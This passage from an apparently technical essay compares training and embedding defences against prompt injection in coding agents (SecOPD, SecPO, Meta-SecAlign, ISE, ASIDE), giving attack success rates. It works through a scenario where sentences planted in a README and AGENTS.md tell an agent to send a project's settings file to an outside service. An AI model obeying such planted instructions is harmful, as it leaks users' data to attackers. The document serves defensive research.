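Meta-SecAlign considerably reduced the success of fixed attacks but barely reduced that of adaptive attacks. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was about ten percentage points lower. A team that tested only with fixed attacks on AgentDojo might choose it over SecOPD without noticing how much weaker it is against adaptive attacks.

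SecOPD differs from the other methods in judging each token of a reply separately. Suppose the model adds the timeout correctly and then also installs a package that an attacker recommends. A single score for the whole reply can't separate the good part from the bad. SecOPD lets the model in training reply to the contaminated input, then asks the original model how probable each token of that reply would be if the input were clean:

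Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, z₍<ₜ₎) − log π(zₜ | contaminated input, z₍<ₜ₎)

Here zₜ is the current token and z₍<ₜ₎ are the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a positive Aₜ more likely and those with a negative Aₜ less likely. The original model's input doesn't include the recommendation, so nothing in it prompts the model to install the package, and the tokens of the installation command would get low scores.

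SecOPD scored as well as the undefended model on average across seven tests of ordinary performance, but it introduced some new errors. In 20 of 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved, the SecOPD model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. Its overall score on the mathematics test was still higher than the undefended model's.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attribute part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to π₀ in its loss. That term keeps the new model close to the original one on contaminated inputs, which are exactly the inputs that the original model handles badly. An ideal model would reply to a contaminated input just as the original model replies to the clean one:

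π_ideal(y | contaminated input) = π₀(y | clean input)

SecPO therefore keeps the same loss but calculates π₀ from the clean input. This gives more weight to the training examples in which the injection had misled the original model most. The researchers also trained on stronger injections, which another model refined in up to 240 attempts.

They then gave an adaptive attacker 800 attempts per task on AgentDojo, and it succeeded in 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The researchers report no noticeable loss in nine tests of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. Stronger attacks may still follow, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

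These methods all need the harness to label each text correctly as trusted or untrusted. The SecPO paper explicitly excludes cases where a model should follow instructions in the data because they serve the user's request. This is reasonable for an assistant that summarizes emails, but it leaves out much of what a coding assistant does with a README.

### Role information in the embeddings

A role marker appears only at the edges of a message, and the model has to keep track of it over what may be thousands of tokens. Another approach attaches the role to every token. Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. Two methods make it depend on the role:

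Instructional segment embeddings (ISE): e = E(x) + s_role

ASIDE: e = E(x) for instructions, and e = R·E(x) for data

ISE adds a learned vector for each role to a token's normal embedding. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embedding, taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The program applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker cannot undo it by writing a delimiter.

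Zverev and colleagues trained the same six small models with ISE, with ASIDE and with the delimiters described earlier. They used 51,800 ordinary request-and-reply examples with no injections. The table averages their published attack success rates over the six models.

| Test | Delimiters and reminder | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
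| StruQ attacks, familiar kind of data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, unfamiliar kind of data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ASIDE had the lowest average attack success rate in every test, but its effect varied by model. On the code part of BIPIA, the rate fell from 13.7% to 3.2% for Mistral 7B and rose from 14.8% to 17.3% for Llama 2 13B. Ordinary performance stayed about the same, except that Mistral 7B did worse on one of the two measures.

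Linear probes suggest why ISE helped so little. With both ISE and ASIDE, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, the signal stayed strong with ASIDE but weakened with ISE to about the level of the model with delimiters.

The researchers also gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions while leaving the text unchanged. ASIDE models then obeyed the injected instructions almost twice as often. This is close to the experiment missing from the work on role confusion, because only the internal role signal changed. It shows that the signal affects obedience in models trained to use it, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of ordinary models.

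The tests used only fixed attacks in single-turn exchanges. A coding agent has more than two roles and may call tools hundreds of times. Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations for additional roles but have not tested this.

### Build steps and planted commands in the same file

Suppose the README in the timeout example explains how to start a local server that the tests need, and AGENTS.md forbids new dependencies. An attacker has added one sentence to each file. The README now lists sending the project's settings file to an outside service as a setup step, and AGENTS.md now requires every network function to report its use to the same service.

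The harness could treat both files as instructions, as data, or as instructions of limited scope. With limited scope, the agent may follow a project file on how to do the requested work, for example which test command or coding style to use. It must not follow instructions in the file to add goals, send data elsewhere or change permissions. The table shows what a model would do if it applied each policy perfectly.

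| Sentence | Instructions | Data | Limited scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the local server (README) | Follows it | Uses it as information if the tests need the server | Follows it when running the tests |
| Add no dependencies (AGENTS.md) | Follows it | May disregard it | Follows it |
| Send the settings file away (README, planted) | Obeys | Ignores it | Refuses, because it sends data elsewhere |
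| Report network use (AGENTS.md, planted) | Obeys | Ignores it | Refuses if the scope covers what the new code does, and may otherwise obey |

Treating the files as instructions lets maintainers keep full control but gives the same control to anyone else who can edit the files, as the attacks with poisoned rule files showed.

Treating instruction files such as AGENTS.md as data makes the model less steerable, particularly by rules that conflict with its default behaviour. For example, it may add a dependency if the rule against doing so has no authority. The developer would have to repeat such rules in every request or tell the agent to follow AGENTS.md. It is unclear how a model trained to ignore all instructions in the data role would respond to being told to follow the file, because the developer has more authority than the file but is asking for behaviour that the training discouraged.

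Codex and Claude Code already mix these policies, since the project file arrives in a user message and a README normally arrives as tool output. Reserving a new role for tool output would protect against the sentence planted in the README but not the one in AGENTS.md. Moving AGENTS.md into that role would protect against both, but the file's legitimate rules would lose authority.

Limited scope would preserve most of the useful control. It also covers injections that ask for something extra without contradicting the user, which the formal hierarchy by Guo and colleagues does not cover. However, it would reduce steerability when legitimate rules fall outside the scope. For example, if a project required its developers to upload test coverage to an outside service, the agent would have to ask the user before doing so.

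None of the defenses described here has been tested with limited scope. One of two plausible ways to limit the scope is to state it in the system prompt. Xu and Wu showed that agents can respond strongly to a priority stated in a sentence added to the user's instructions, although their experiment involved no attacker.

Defences can also be built into training. SecPO and SecOPD teach a model to behave as if the injection were missing and the rest of the file were still there, so it does not have to ignore the whole file. For example, the clean input could be a README with real build steps, and the contaminated input could be the same README with a planted command. The original model would follow the build steps in the clean version, and the new model would learn to do the same when the command is present. The training set would need to include many such files, because a model that only sees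 unrelated questions as injections may learn to ignore every instruction in the data.

Even then, some planted commands would look legitimate, like the supposed security check in the AI Now Institute's demonstration. The same sentence about installing a package can be correct in one project and malicious in another, and the model cannot tell which from the sentence's role or wording.

### Why permissions still matter

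A misled model causes damage only if the harness carries out what it asks for:

P(damage) = P(model requests a harmful action) × P(action succeeds, given the request)

The defences in the template and in training reduce the first probability, while permissions and isolation reduce the second. If the operating system denies the agent network access, the agent cannot send the settings file away, even if an attacker has 800 attempts to improve the wording of the README. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend limiting an agent's tools and actions even when its model has had their training.

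Permissions offer less protection against the sentence planted in AGENTS.md. The agent needs permission to edit the project's code, so it can add the reporting function even while isolated. The function will then send data when someone runs the program elsewhere.
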